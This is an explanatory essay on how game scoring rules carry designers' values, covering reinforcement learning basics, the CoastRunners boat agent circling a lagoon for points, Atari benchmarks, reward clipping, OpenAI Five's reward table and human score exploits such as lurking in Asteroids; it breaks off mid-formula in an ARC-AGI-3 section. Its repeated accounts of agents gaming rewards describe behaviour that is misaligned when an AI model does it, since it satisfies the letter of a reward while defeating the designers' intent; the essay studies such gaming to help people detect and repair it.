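# How scoring rules in games carry their designers' values, and how agents exploit them

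## Scores, rewards and what designers intend

A scoring rule is the complete procedure that turns events in a game into points, a time or a result, including the conditions that end play. People write these rules for other people, but artificial intelligence researchers also use them to train software. A program plays a game many thousands of times and adjusts its behaviour to raise its score. The program picks up the judgements about good play that the designer built into the rule. It may also find ways of scoring that the designer did not foresee and would not have wanted.

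*Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), an OpenAI post by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, describes an often-retold case from the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Most players take the aim to be finishing quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. OpenAI assumed that the score would reflect how well a player raced, and included the game in an internal benchmark for racing games.

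The trained agent found a lagoon off the main route with three targets that reappeared a while after a boat knocked them down. It drove repeatedly in a wide circle, timed to reach the targets just as they came back. It caught fire, rammed other boats, went the wrong way along the track and never finished. Its score averaged about 20 percent above that of human players and was higher than any boat could earn by completing the course normally.

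OpenAI did not report the raw scores, the number of human players or their skill level, so the 20 percent figure is a weak measurement. Whatever the exact figure, a table of benchmark results would have listed this agent as better than people at racing, even though it never finished a race in the game.

### What a learning agent maximises

The CoastRunners program was a reinforcement learning agent. In *Introduction*, the first chapter of their textbook on reinforcement learning, Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto define it as learning what to do to maximise a numerical signal. Nobody tells the learner which actions to take, so it has to try them to find out which ones increase the signal.

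The agent is the part that learns and chooses, and everything else is its environment. In the boat race, the agent steers, while the boat, the water, the targets and the points counter belong to the environment. In their third chapter, *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, Sutton and Barto place the reward computation outside the agent, even when the agent knows exactly how the reward is computed, because the reward defines the task and the agent must not be able to change it at will.

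Play goes in steps. At each step the agent receives some description of the situation and picks an action, and one step later it receives a single number, the reward. With a game score as the source, the reward is usually the change in the score since the last step. A policy is the agent's way of behaving: for every situation, the probability that it takes each available action. An episode is one complete play, from a reset to an ending such as a finish line or a time limit. What the agent learns to maximise is the return, the sum of all the rewards still to come, usually with later rewards counting for less:

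Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + …

Here Gₜ is the return from step t onwards, each R is the reward at one step, and γ (gamma) is the discount factor, a number from 0 to 1. Each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by γ, so only the next reward counts when γ is 0, and distant rewards count almost in full as γ approaches 1.

Some invented numbers show how much hangs on this. Suppose a boat can reach the finish in 500 steps for a prize of 1,000 points, or can circle for ever at one point per step. With γ at 0.99 the prize, seen from the starting line, is worth about 6.6 points (1,000 × 0.99⁴⁹⁹). The circling is worth 1/(1 − 0.99), which is 100. Circling wins by a factor of fifteen. With γ at 1 there is no discounting, and the result depends on when play ends: circling overtakes the prize once an episode can run past 1,000 steps. So a discount factor and a time limit, neither of which looks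 like a statement of what anybody wants, can settle between them whether finishing a race is worthwhile. (The real CoastRunners agent needed no help from discounting, since circling won on raw points.)

Intent means what the people who made or chose a scoring rule wanted players or agents to do. A proxy is a measurable quantity that stands in for the goal, as points for targets did for racing well in OpenAI's case. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) gives the example of a cleaning robot that may use more bleach when it cleans more. Bleach use therefore looks like a fair measure of cleaning, until somebody rewards the robot for it and the robot pours bleach down the drain. Points were presumably a fair measure of racing as long as the players were people who wanted to finish, because the route to the finish ran past the targets.

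Reward hacking means getting a high reward in a way that satisfies the rule as written but not its intent. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) call this "specification gaming", which is also the title of their article. Amodei and colleagues observe that, for the agent, a bug in the reward is part of how the environment works, so exploiting it is as valid as any other strategy. In *AI Finds A Way*, a collection of surprising results from across machine learning, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) sort reward hacking into two overlapping kinds. In one, the reward itself encourages the wrong behavior; in the other, the environment has glitches or missing constraints that let the agent get round the challenge. They put CoastRunners under the first, but add that the agent would probably not have learned to circle if the targets had been laid out differently or there had been no lagoon, so a reward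 can't be judged without looking at the game around it.

Sutton and Barto write in the *Finite Markov Decision Processes* chapter of their textbook that a chess program should be rewarded only for winning. If it is also rewarded for taking pieces, it may learn to take them even when that loses the game. Similarly, an agent rewarded for hitting targets on a race course may learn to hit them instead of trying to win the race.

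Rewarding only the goal can also fail, as one of the chapter's exercises shows. A robot in a maze gets 1 for escaping and 0 at all other times, with no discounting. After a while it stops improving, because every escape earns 1, whether it takes ten steps or ten thousand. The designer wanted a quick escape, but the rule doesn't reward speed. A reward of −1 for every step spent in the maze would make quicker escapes score higher.

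### Why game scores became rewards

Game scores are full of captured pawns. Researchers adopted them as rewards all the same, partly for convenience and partly on principle.

The principle comes from Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues (2012), in *The Arcade Learning Environment*. Their platform connects learning agents to emulated games for the Atari 2600, a home console from 1977. They wanted to test general competence and objected to using a handful of adjustable problems, because a method can end up fitted to its test. They argued that tests should be varied, interesting enough to resemble what an agent might meet in practice, and created by an independent party so as to be "free of experimenter's bias". The console had over 500 games, whose makers had no stake in how any algorithm performed.

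Scores are also convenient because they are already numbers. Bellemare and colleagues typically used the change in score from one frame to the next as the reward. To add a game to the platform, a programmer had to write little more than the game's reward function and ending condition. The emulator could run at up to 6,000 frames a second, a hundred times faster than a person plays.

Four years later, OpenAI applied the idea to the web with *Universe* (2016), software that let an agent operate almost any program through screen pixels, keyboard and mouse. The first release had 1,000 Flash games, which ran in a web browser, but only 100 of them came with a reward function. Researchers can read an Atari game's score from the console's memory, but Flash games store scores in too many different ways, so OpenAI trained an image-recognition network to read them off the screen. When it asked the public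 for more programs, it said good candidates had an on-screen number or well-defined objectives.

Racing games were especially welcome. In *Building Better AI with Kongregate Games*, Clark told web-game makers that their games came in genres with a lot of variation, so an agent might learn the basic principles of racing by playing many racing games. The post's example is Neon Racer, where a player gains points by hitting red cars and avoiding purple ones. Clark says the agent first matched a talented human player's scores and then reached top scores, using the game's "boost" ability. By that description, hitting red cars is the aim of the game, so high scores and good play coincided. When OpenAI used the same kind of reward in CoastRunners, the agent drove its boat in circles.

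CoastRunners belongs to this web-game effort, and OpenAI introduced it as one of the games the company was training on with Universe. Dharna and colleagues mistakenly call it an Atari game and place it in the Arcade Learning Environment, which holds only Atari 2600 games.

Using independently made games stopped a laboratory from tilting the test towards its own method, but the score still reflected the game maker's judgements about good play, which were meant for people. Dharna and colleagues note that researchers like games because years of refinement have fitted many of them to guide human players towards skill, but that a game that teaches a person well may give a learning agent a poor signal. A person can also hold several goals in order of importance, with the race first and the points second, while the agent gets only the points. Whoever made CoastRunners could leave finishing out of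 the score because people who start a boat race already want to finish it. Nobody in the laboratory chose that omission or noticed it before training.

### The three parties behind a score

A score in a research paper reflects choices by the game maker, who wrote the original rule; the environment builder, who adapted the game for training agents; and the evaluator, who decided how to report the results. One team may fill two of these roles, as OpenAI did with CoastRunners, but the choices are still distinct and can go wrong in different ways.

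The maker of CoastRunners decided that targets earn points, where they stand, and that they reappear. Krakovna and colleagues instead say that the agent received a shaping reward for hitting the targets, meaning an extra reward for intermediate steps, added to make a distant goal learnable. In that case, the environment builder would have given the targets their value. OpenAI's own account is the better authority, and it describes the points as part of the game's normal scoring. The agent would have behaved the same either way, but the difference matters to anyone trying to prevent a repeat, because the builder either added a bad reward or trusted the game maker's.

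People who build environments make many design decisions even when they leave a game's scoring unchanged. In the Atari game Tennis, an agent can play forever by refusing to serve, so Bellemare and colleagues added an option to end episodes after a set number of frames. They also tuned the discount factor, along with other settings, on five training games, so they chose how much early points counted relative to later ones based on what made the agents learn. On OpenAI's Universe platform, the reward was whatever number the image network read from the screen. When OpenAI released a second platform, Gym Retro, it conceded that Universe environments had often been unreliable because they detected the state of the game from the screen.

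The evaluator then chooses what to average and what to compare it with. For each learning method and game, Bellemare and colleagues ran 5,000 training episodes and then 500 more with learning switched off, cut every episode at five minutes of play, and averaged over 30 such trials. Their human figure came from a beginner who had never played an Atari 2600 game, averaged over five episodes. They said plainly that it was no accurate human-level benchmark. They also reported what the best single action earns if an agent repeats it from start to finish:

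| Game | Beginner | Best single action, repeated | Best learning agent (2012) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 620 | 650 | 987 |
| Seaquest | 156 | 160 | 665 |
| H.E.R.O. | 6,087 | 0 | 6,459 |

A policy that ignores the screen slightly exceeds the human score in Asterix and Seaquest but earns nothing in H.E.R.O. Beating the human score therefore shows very little about an agent's skill in the first two games and a good deal more in the third, although all three results would look alike in a summary. In Tennis, Double Dunk and Journey Escape, doing nothing beat every learning agent, because an agent that does not play never loses a point.

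CoastRunners also went wrong at this last stage. The score accurately counted targets hit, but the evaluator wrongly labelled it a measure of racing.

### Two questions about any high score

When an agent scores highly, the first question is how much of its apparent skill came from the scoring rule. A rule that rewards each small step towards a goal guides the agent there, whereas an agent rewarded late or rarely must work out more of the steps itself. Bellemare and colleagues gave this kind of explanation for their agents' trouble with Tennis, where winning a point takes fairly elaborate behaviour but very simple behaviour avoids losing one. Researchers can test how much the rule contributes by changing it or removing parts of it and measuring how far performance falls.

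The other question is how agents depart from what designers intend. Collecting the same reward repeatedly, as in the lagoon, is one of several patterns. Evidence for the others comes from AI experiments and from speedrunners, who compete to finish games as fast as possible under published rules. The same features of a rule bear on both questions. Targets along a route show a learner where to go, but the CoastRunners agent left the course to hit the targets in the lagoon.

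How much a loophole matters depends on what the score is for. Krakovna and colleagues point out that someone who is only testing a learning algorithm can take a loophole as a good sign, because the algorithm found a way to achieve the objective it was given. For someone who wants the boat to race, the same loophole is a failure. They also argue that better algorithms make the problem worse, because a strong one may find an intricate unintended solution that a weak one would miss. A scoring rule that has worked with weak agents may therefore fail with a stronger one.

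A reader who can answer both questions can identify the values a scoring rule contains and estimate how much of a performance those values account for. The reader can also tell an exploit from a merely surprising strategy, search for exploits before trusting a score, and repair the rule when they find one.

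## What scores do for human players

The makers of CoastRunners wrote its points system for people. Besides trying to maximise a score, people use it to see who is ahead, compare one game with the next and settle tournaments, according to the design notes in Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam's *topical media & game development*. The designer has to choose which actions earn points and how many. In Pac-Man, players earn points by eating pills, catching ghosts after a power pill, or picking up a bonus object when one appears. Designers often include several sources of points like this to encourage different tactics.

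Players also learn from a score. In Asteroids, an arcade game that Atari released in 1979, the player steers a ship and shoots drifting rocks, which break into smaller and faster ones. A large rock is worth 20 points, a medium one 50 and a small one 100, so a beginner can tell from the points which shots are hard. The score also paces the game, because players earn an extra ship every 10,000 points, and those who improve get a longer turn for the same coin.

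A score also determines what players care about during the game. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen (2019) reports in *Games and the Art of Agency* that Reiner Knizia, a veteran designer of German board games, calls the scoring system his most important resource because it creates the players' motivations. Nguyen describes friends who open a new board game and learn from the rulebook that whoever collects the most green tokens wins. None of them cared about green tokens before, but they try hard to collect them during the game. Afterwards they put the tokens away in a plastic bag and lose all interest in them.

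### Mechanics, dynamics and aesthetics

Designers write rules, but they want players to have a certain experience. *MDA* (Hunicke, LeBlanc and Zubek, 2004) describes the gap between the two by splitting a game into three layers. Mechanics are the game's components at the level of data and algorithms, including scoring rules. Dynamics are the behaviour that results when the mechanics run and players act on them. Aesthetics are the emotional responses the designer hopes to produce. The paper suggests replacing the word "fun" with eight terms: sensation, fantasy, narrative, challenge, fellowship, discovery, expression and submission (a game as a pastime). For example, charades is more about fellowship than challenge, while challenge is a main element of the shooter Quake.

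The designer can edit only the mechanics, and the effects on the other two layers are hard to foresee. Hunicke and colleagues use Monopoly as their main example. As the leaders get richer, they can charge the others more, so the poor get poorer. Before long only one or two players have any reason to care what happens, though no rule specifies this. A designer could tax the rich or subsidise the poor, but players lose track of how they are doing if the tax takes complicated arithmetic. So the designer has to adjust the numbers, watch people play and adjust them again. The paper also mentions golf, whose mechanics include balls, clubs, sand traps and water hazards, and whose dynamics sometimes include clubs ending up in the water.

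*MDA* offers a vocabulary and some worked examples, but it doesn't test whether designers who use it make better games. Its vocabulary still describes CoastRunners well. The points for targets and the rule that targets reappear are mechanics, and driving in circles is a dynamic that follows from them. The excitement of a race is an aesthetic, and it played no part in the agent's training, whereas a human tester who got bored circling the lagoon would have complained.

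### Why players accept unnecessary obstacles

The philosopher Bernard Suits gave the best-known account of what a player agrees to. In his short version, playing a game is "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". Nguyen also sets out the longer version, which has four parts. The pre-lusory goal is a state of affairs that can be described without mentioning the game, such as a ball passing through a hoop. The constitutive rules forbid efficient ways of bringing it about, such as using a ladder. The lusory goal is to bring it about by the permitted means. The lusory attitude is the player's willingness to accept both the goal and the rules for the sake of the activity they make possible. Without that attitude, a marathon runner who only wanted to be at the finish line would take a taxi.

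Nguyen thinks Suits's account describes one important form of play, but not all play as Suits believed, because make-believe games may have no obstacles. The account still applies well to games with scores, and it shows what is missing when an agent plays one. Most marathon runners wouldn't take a taxi even if no officials enforced the rules. A learning agent has no lusory attitude, so the only rules that affect its behavior are those that the program enforces or the reward reflects.

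Nguyen adds that designers create a temporary agency. They choose the player's goals and abilities as well as the obstacles, and the player takes on that role for an hour or two. In achievement play, people do this because they want to win, or want what winning brings, such as money. In striving play, they take on the wish to win because they want the struggle. Nguyen played racquetball with his wife for health and enjoyment, and argues that it would make sense to turn down free lessons from a professional, because winning every match would ruin the games. Falling over in Twister is funny only if the players were really trying to stay up.

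To become absorbed in a game, a striving player has to set aside the larger purpose for a while and treat winning as if it mattered for its own sake. Nguyen tells of a ten-year-old who enjoyed beating his father at Monopoly so much that he kept giving his father free cash to prolong the game. This served the boy's enjoyment well, but he had missed this part of how games work.

Sometimes people adopt a score's simpler goal and do not go back to their own values. In *Value Capture*, Nguyen (2024) defines value capture as what happens when an agent has values that are rich, subtle or still forming, its surroundings present a simplified version of them, often a number, and that version, unaltered, comes to dominate the agent's decisions. Two friends of a relative of Nguyen's skipped operas and dinners on a European holiday because they had not reached their Fitbit step goals. Nguyen also cites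 research by the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder, who report that prospective law students stopped asking what kind of legal education they wanted once a magazine began to rank the schools.

In *The Score*, published in January 2026, Thi Nguyen asks why scores that delight people in games can feel alienating elsewhere. He answered in a public talk, reported in the Tanner Humanities Center's *Thi Nguyen on gamification, scoring systems, and value capture* (2026), that people choose to play a game and can ask afterwards whether it was worth the effort, while institutional scores are often compulsory and never finish.

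Under Nguyen's definition, value capture can happen to the people who train an agent, but not to an agent trained only on points, because it has no richer values to lose. He also describes a milder form, "application capture", in which people keep stating their old values but judge each case by the metric. This describes a research group that wants general competence but picks its methods by average game score. Nguyen contrasts application capture with the controlled use of a proxy, where someone counts steps for a few months and then asks whether they feel healthier. An evaluator can make a similar check by watching the agent play.

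### What the points leave out

A scoring rule can have large gaps and still be safe for people. Players get bored of repeating a tedious action even when it scores well, and shame discourages them from playing in ways their friends would despise. They move on to the next level out of curiosity, even if staying put would earn more points. They also arrive with a sense of the game's point, as they do at a boat race. These tendencies make up for what the designer left out, so testing the game on more people of the same sort may never expose the gaps.

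An agent trained only on points has none of these restraints unless somebody builds them in. It earns as many points for the thousandth lap of a lagoon as for the first, and it faces no social pressure to stop.

That is the usual argument, and much of it is right. But it makes people sound better behaved than they are.

### Lurking in Asteroids

Besides the rocks, Asteroids has flying saucers that shoot at the player. The large saucer fires at random and is worth 200 points. The small one aims and is worth 990, according to *Asteroids Disassembly*, McFadden's (2021) annotated version of the program code. A large rock with all its fragments is worth 520 points (20 + 2 × 50 + 4 × 100), so the four in the first wave are worth 2,080, while three small saucers are worth 2,970. On those numbers, a player who could shoot small saucers safely had little reason to shoot asteroids.

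Within about three months, players found a way to hunt the small saucers. David Owen described it in Esquire in February 1981 (republished by The Stacks Reader as *Invasion of the Asteroids*). Players shot all but one or two small rocks and waited near the edge of the screen. A new wave could not start while a rock remained, but small saucers kept coming. If a saucer appeared on the player's side, the player shot it before it could fire. If it appeared on the far side, the player fired away from it, off the near edge, because bullets that leave one side of the screen come back on the other and would hit the saucer from behind. The saucers could not aim across the edge in the same way. Every ten or so saucers also earned an extra ship, so a player who was good at this could make some mistakes and keep playing.

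The designers had put the saucers on a steadily shortening timer to keep players from sitting idle. Lurkers turned that penalty into their income.

Atari's engineers had played the game for about six months before it went on sale, and their best score was around 90,000. When they heard that players were running the counter past its limit of 99,990, they refused to believe it until someone from marketing drove them to an arcade. Eugene Lipkin, then president of Atari's coin-operated games division, told Owen that "people had figured out that there was a safe place on the screen."

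Owen despised lurking, which he called "a weakling's strategy" and compared to fishing with dynamite. He admitted that it took a steady eye, but said that once a player learned how, the game ceased to exist. Plenty of people evidently lurked anyway. Arcade operators worried about money, since a coin that used to buy ninety minutes at most could now buy twenty-two hours. Atari offered them a replacement chip with a revised program for existing machines.

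Atari went further in the sequel, *Asteroids Deluxe*, released in April 1981. Saucers could now shoot across the edge of the screen, so the safe place was gone. A new enemy, which Atari's vice-president of engineering Lyle Rains called "the snowflake", broke into half a dozen guided missiles that chased the ship more persistently as the score rose. These changes dealt with lurkers but made the game harder for everybody else. Owen played the prototype four times and never got past 10,000 points.

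### How record-keepers limit point farming

People who keep high-score tables for old games can't change the machine, as Atari could, so they add their own rules about which scores count. Speedrunners do something similar with their categories. Twin Galaxies, a long-established record-keeper, bans glitches, continues and "leeching" in its default category for games on the Nintendo Entertainment System. Under its definition, quoted in Old School Gamer Magazine in January 2024, a player leeches by piling up points through activity that does not contribute to reaching the next stage, when nothing prevents the player from going on. Players should always be making "a meaningful or conservative attempt towards progression".

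An Old School Gamer Magazine article by a holder of scoring records gives an example from the fighting game P.O.W.: Prisoners of War. Two enemies behind the first doorway come back to life whenever the player re-enters, and killing them earns points every time. A player could repeat this until the score counter reached its maximum. By custom, most players accept two re-entries after the first visit, but not everyone agrees, and Twin Galaxies members can vote against a score if they think the player leeched too much. Castlevania has a clock, so players may leech as much as they like before time runs out. Twin Galaxies also has tournament settings, which record the score when the player loses the fifth life.

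The author calls the leeching rule the most ambiguous and subjective in the scoring world. An environment builder could easily copy the clock and the five-life limit into a program, but could not directly copy the leeching rule, because it depends on people judging what a player was trying to do.

A written rule also needs somebody to enforce it. The MAME Action Replay Page collects recordings of arcade games played on an emulator, and its Rule 2h says players may not gain points continuously "without some degree of risk" and must keep moving to complete a level. In *Rolling Crash leeching spot*, a player called Cicca (2020) complained that the top score in Rolling Crash broke the spirit of the competition. The recording showed someone avoiding the end of a level to collect the same bonus over and over, which raised the score from 18,252 points to about 100,000. Three months later Cicca was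 still asking for a reply. A moderator eventually watched the recording, which took a few minutes even at more than 22 times normal speed, and the site threw out the score.

Other record-keepers allow leeching. Atari Compendium's *ATARI VCS/2600 Scoreboard* accepts it but bans glitches and scoring anomalies, so a score earned by leeching could set a record there and be disqualified elsewhere.

### How far human restraint goes

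Rules like these are needed because boredom and shame don't reliably stop players from exploiting gaps in the scoring. Some of what looks like restraint is also just ignorance. In the arcade shooter Galaxian, the best score from the 1980s was below 400,000. In 2009 Art Van Vliet found a place on the screen where enemy fire could not reach the ship, and the record rose to 2 million, as Twin Galaxies recounts in *The Challenge Of Marathon Galaga & A 15,999,990 Point Elephant*. Earlier players would presumably have parked there too if they had known about it.

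Competition explains part of this, as Nguyen's distinction would suggest, since a player who cares mainly about the record has less to lose by spoiling the game. But people also exploit scores when there is nothing to win. Soren Johnson, a designer on the Civilization strategy games, collected cases in Game Developer's *Water Finds a Crack* (2011). In Civilization 3, chopping down a forest gave the nearest city 10 units of production, and workers could later replant the forest, so players covered their empires with workers planting and chopping. In the role-playing game Morrowind, many players ran into a wall for hours because it raised their character's athletics skill.

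Civilization's most persistent exploit was to build huge numbers of tiny cities. Each city worked its home tile without needing a citizen, so a city of two citizens worked three tiles (1.5 per citizen), while a city of twenty worked 21 (1.05 per citizen). Running a hundred cities was miserable, but Johnson says that players, given the opportunity, "will optimize the fun out of a game". He says they knew they were breaking Civilization and often "simply couldn't stop themselves".

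In *Austin Game Conference 2003 Keynote Theory of Fun*, Raph Koster (2003) told designers that they were losing a battle against the human brain. He argued that clever players who see an optimal path take it instead of the "intended gameplay", which makes the game predictable and then boring. On this view, players get bored only after they have exploited a rule, so boredom doesn't stop them from exploiting it. In *Boring Tactics* (gangles.ca, 2021), a designer describes habitually reloading a saved game whenever a plan went wrong, and enjoying Deathloop because it took that option away. The designer thought better incentives would not have been enough, because the temptation to reload would have remained.

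Nguyen's account of absorption suggests why. If players have to treat winning as a final end during the game, they have put out of mind the purpose that would give them a reason to stop chopping trees. In the racquetball case, he turns down the lessons between matches but plays to win on court. While absorbed in a game of Civilization, a player may have much in common with a reinforcement learning agent.

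None of these writers counted how many players exploit a rule and how many leave it alone, and designers probably hear most from the players who push hardest. Restraint may well be common, but it is too unreliable to explain by itself why a rule works for people and fails for agents. The more dependable difference is that people get tired, step back, complain and change the rules. Operators went to Atari about lurking, and Cicca kept asking about Rolling Crash. An agent in training will not report a loophole it exploits, so somebody else has to look for it.

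Competition makes it even harder for players to hold back. Johnson notes that in multiplayer Civilization, players who didn't rearrange every city on every turn fell behind those who did. Reinforcement learning puts similar pressure on an agent throughout training.

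## Listing the value judgements in a scoring rule

Since an agent will not report a loophole, somebody has to read the scoring rule before training starts. A good way to read it is to write it out as a price list, with a line for every event that changes the score, and then to answer seven questions:

1. Which event does the program detect?
2. How many points is it worth, compared with the other lines?
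3. Can a player make it happen again, and how soon?
4. What does it cost in time, risk or missed chances?
5. When does play end, and does this event end it?
6. What would a person care about that earns nothing?
7. Who decided each of these things: the game maker, the environment builder or the evaluator?

The answer to question 1 is often narrower than the event's name suggests. *Gym-μRTS* (2021) describes a small strategy game for training agents, in which an agent gets 1 point for each valid attack order. The agent gets the point on the first of the attack's five frames, before the attack has any effect, so the rule rewards ordering attacks rather than hurting the enemy.

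### A toy race

Suppose a boat race pays 100 points for finishing and 10 for each of ten targets along the course. A lap takes 60 seconds, and crossing the line ends play. Three of the targets reappear, and a boat can circle through them every 5 seconds. (All these numbers are invented, and the sums below ignore the time it takes to reach the loop.)

| Event | Points | Repeatable? | Time needed |
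|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing the finish line | 100 | No, play ends | 60 seconds |
| Hitting all ten targets on the way round | 100 | Once per lap | None beyond the lap |
| Hitting the three loop targets | 30 | Yes, without limit | 5 seconds |
| Overtaking, or staying on the course | 0 | | |

With a limit of 60 seconds, racing earns 200 points. Circling earns 360, from twelve loops at 30 points each. Racing draws level when the finishing bonus is 260 and wins above that. The break-even bonus depends on the time limit, though:

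| Time limit | Racing | Circling | Bonus at which racing draws level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 50 (five targets, no finish) | 180 | None, the finish is out of reach |
| 60 seconds | 200 | 360 | 260 |
| 120 seconds | 200 | 720 | 620 |
| 300 seconds | 200 | 1,800 | 1,700 |

A designer who calculated the scores for a 60-second limit might set the bonus at 300, so that racing earns 400 points and circling earns 360. If a colleague later doubles the time limit, circling earns 720 and beats racing again. But the best plan is to circle for the first minute and race in the second, which earns 760. The boat then finishes just as time runs out, so a designer who checked only whether it finished would not notice the problem.

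The ending rule matters as much as the bonus. If play continued after the finish and every lap earned full points, two laps would score 800 points in two minutes, and racing from the start would be the best strategy.

### Settings that change the prices

Researchers also change how much each outcome counts through settings that look purely technical. *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning* (Mnih et al., 2015) describes a well-known example, the deep Q-network that DeepMind trained on 49 Atari games. During training, the researchers clipped the rewards so that every gain in score counted as 1, every loss as −1, and no change as 0. Scores vary enormously between Atari games, and clipping let the researchers use the same learning settings for all of them. They acknowledged that the agent could no longer tell a large reward from a small one.

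Clipping can change which policy is best. In a one-minute game, for example, a gem might be worth 500 points and take 10 seconds to fetch, while a coin is worth 10 points and takes 2 seconds. Fetching only gems earns 3,000 points, and fetching only coins earns 300. After clipping, each prize counts as 1, so six gems earn 6 and thirty coins earn 30, and an agent that learns perfectly will ignore the gems. If the evaluator then reports the ordinary game score, as Mnih and colleagues did, the agent will score a tenth of what a gem collector would, even though it did what its training rewarded.

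In the toy race, clipping makes a lap worth 11 and a minute of circling worth 36. Even a finishing bonus of a million points would count as only 1. Clipping can also remove an exploit. The arcade version of Asteroids gave 990 points for a small saucer, so players lurked. Clearing a large rock takes seven hits, so under clipping it would be worth as much as seven saucers, and players would have much less reason to lurk.

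In games with several lives, Mnih and colleagues also ended each training episode when the agent lost a life. Suppose a minute of play remains, the player has a spare ship and scores about 10 points a second, and a reckless dive would win 500 points but destroy the current ship. In the full game, the dive is a clear gain because the player keeps scoring with the spare ship. In training, the dive ends the episode, so the agent would give up about 600 points to get 500, and it learns not to dive. It also gains nothing from an extra life, since points scored after a death don't count.

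The discount factor is easier to judge in seconds than in steps. DQN used 0.99 and chose an action about fifteen times a second, so a reward 30 seconds away counted for about 1 percent of its value. If it had chosen once a second, the same reward would have counted for about 74 percent. Changing how often an agent acts therefore also changes how much delayed rewards count, unless the designer adjusts the discount factor to match.

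### The price list for Dota 2

Few teams have published their price lists in as much detail as Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019), in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Dota 2 is a strategy game in which two teams of five heroes defend bases in opposite corners of a map, and a team wins by destroying a building called the ancient in the other base. OpenAI Five, the system that Berner and colleagues built at OpenAI, beat the world champions 2–0 in April 2019. The team wanted to maximise the probability of winning, but gave the agents many smaller rewards for things that human players generally agree are good. These are some of them:

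| Event | Reward | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Winning the game | 5 | Every hero on the team |
| Destroying a barracks | 6 | Every hero on the team |
| Destroying a tower (first to fourth tier) | 2.25, 3, 4.5, 2.25 | Every hero on the team |
| Losing the courier, which carries items | −2 | Every hero on the team |
| Dying | −1 | That hero |
| Killing an enemy hero | −0.6 | That hero |
| Gaining gold | 0.006 per unit | That hero |
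| Being in the wrong lane | −0.15 per second | That hero |

The penalty for dying is small, equal to the points a hero earns from 167 units of gold. Destroying a first-tier tower earns the five heroes 11.25 points in total, so counting only the tower and the deaths, a team would still gain points if all five died destroying it. A hero loses slightly more points for spending seven seconds in the wrong lane than for dying. The lane penalty enforces a human convention about where heroes should stand.

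A hero is rewarded for gold when it gains it, and keeps the reward even if it later spends or loses the gold. The designers therefore valued earning gold rather than holding it. A full health bar is worth 2 points, on a curve that makes the lower half of the bar worth about two and a half times as much as the upper half. Berner and colleagues set that curve once and never tuned it.

The most misleading line is the one for killing an enemy, which looks like a penalty for doing something useful. A kill also brings gold and experience, which have their own rewards, and the designers subtracted 0.6 because they thought the total was too high. To work out how the designers valued an event, a reader has to add up all the lines it triggers.

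A barracks is worth more than a win at the start of a match, but its value falls as the match goes on. Heroes grow much stronger over time, so late play would otherwise produce most of the reward and the agents would neglect the opening. To prevent this, the team multiplied every reward except the one for winning or losing by 0.6 for each ten minutes played. A barracks that falls after 45 minutes is worth about 0.6, while a win is still worth 5.

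Discounting has the opposite effect. In the standard run of one experiment, Berner and colleagues used a horizon of 180 seconds, so a reward three minutes away loses nearly two-thirds of its value. At the start of a 45-minute match, the final victory is worth less than a millionth of its listed value. An agent learning to play the opening is therefore guided almost entirely by towers, gold and the other small rewards.

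Even selfishness was a setting. The team called it team spirit, written τ (tau), and used it to mix each hero's own reward ρᵢ with the team's average ρ̄:

rᵢ = (1 − τ)ρᵢ + τρ̄

A hero that dies takes the whole penalty when τ is 0, and all five heroes on the team share it equally when τ is 1. The designers eventually wanted τ to be 1, but found that lower values early in training gave each hero clearer feedback on its own fighting. They also subtracted the opposing team's average reward from each hero's reward, so that nothing could benefit both teams.

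Some judgements never appear in OpenAI Five's reward because the agents could not act on them. Hand-written scripts bought items, chose which abilities to improve and controlled the courier, so a win is no evidence that the agents had learned to buy items well. The agents could also play only 17 of the game's 117 heroes.

The public results did not use these points either. OpenAI, now acting as evaluator, counted wins, and reported that its agents won 99.4 percent of 7,257 games against the public. Those wins included 3,140 games that people abandoned. Excluding them lowers the figure to about 99.0 percent, so counting them was generous but made little difference.

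Berner and colleagues wrote most of the list at the start of the project, from their own familiarity with the game. *Gym-μRTS* also uses weights that its designers picked by hand, with very little tuning. An agent there earns 10 points for winning and 4 for each combat unit it produces, so three units are worth more than victory. The paper acknowledges that agents can earn more from such intermediate behaviour than from winning. Its designers avoided a very large reward for winning because, in their experience, large rewards could make learning worse. Some weights may therefore reflect the limits of the learning algorithm rather than anyone's view of good play.

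### Putting a price on sportsmanship

Racing drivers are supposed to compete hard without driving into each other, and whether a collision is acceptable depends on who caused it. Sony's racing agent, Gran Turismo Sophy, had to learn these norms. *Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning* (Wurman et al., 2022) describes a scoring rule that rewarded the agent for progress along the track and for overtaking, and penalised it for leaving the course or hitting a wall. The rule also included three penalties for contact with other cars: one for any collision, one for running into a car from behind, and one for collisions likely to count as unsporting.

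The first of these applied even when the other driver was at fault. That would be unfair to a person, but a program can detect contact far more reliably than blame. Record-keepers have the same difficulty with leeching, so they ask people to judge a recording. Sophy's designers couldn't have a steward judge every collision in training, so they used a cruder rule and accepted that it would sometimes punish an innocent driver.

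The size of such a penalty is a judgement about how much winning matters. If it is too small, an agent can gain by pushing a rival off the road, and if it is too large, the agent gives way whenever another car comes close. The designers had to choose the number by watching how the agent drove, because no rulebook specifies the right one.

### How ARC-AGI-3 scores efficiency

An evaluator can add values to a game without changing the game itself. In *SPEEDRUNBENCH*, Fujinuma, Kamahori and colleagues (2026) had language models play Pokémon Blue as far as the first gym badge. The human record is about 40,400 frames. Claude Opus 5 needed roughly 160,000, GPT-5.6 Sol about 283,000 and Grok 4.6 about 477,000. The three runs would be equal if scored on completion, but they differ widely when scored on time, with the slowest taking nearly twelve times as long as the record.

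A more elaborate rule of this sort belongs to ARC-AGI-3, a set of 135 small puzzle games that come without instructions. Players have to work out both the controls and the goal. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains that the designers regard intelligence as efficiency, and that they made an "opinionated decision" to measure it by counting actions. For each level that an agent completes:

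level score = (h / a)²

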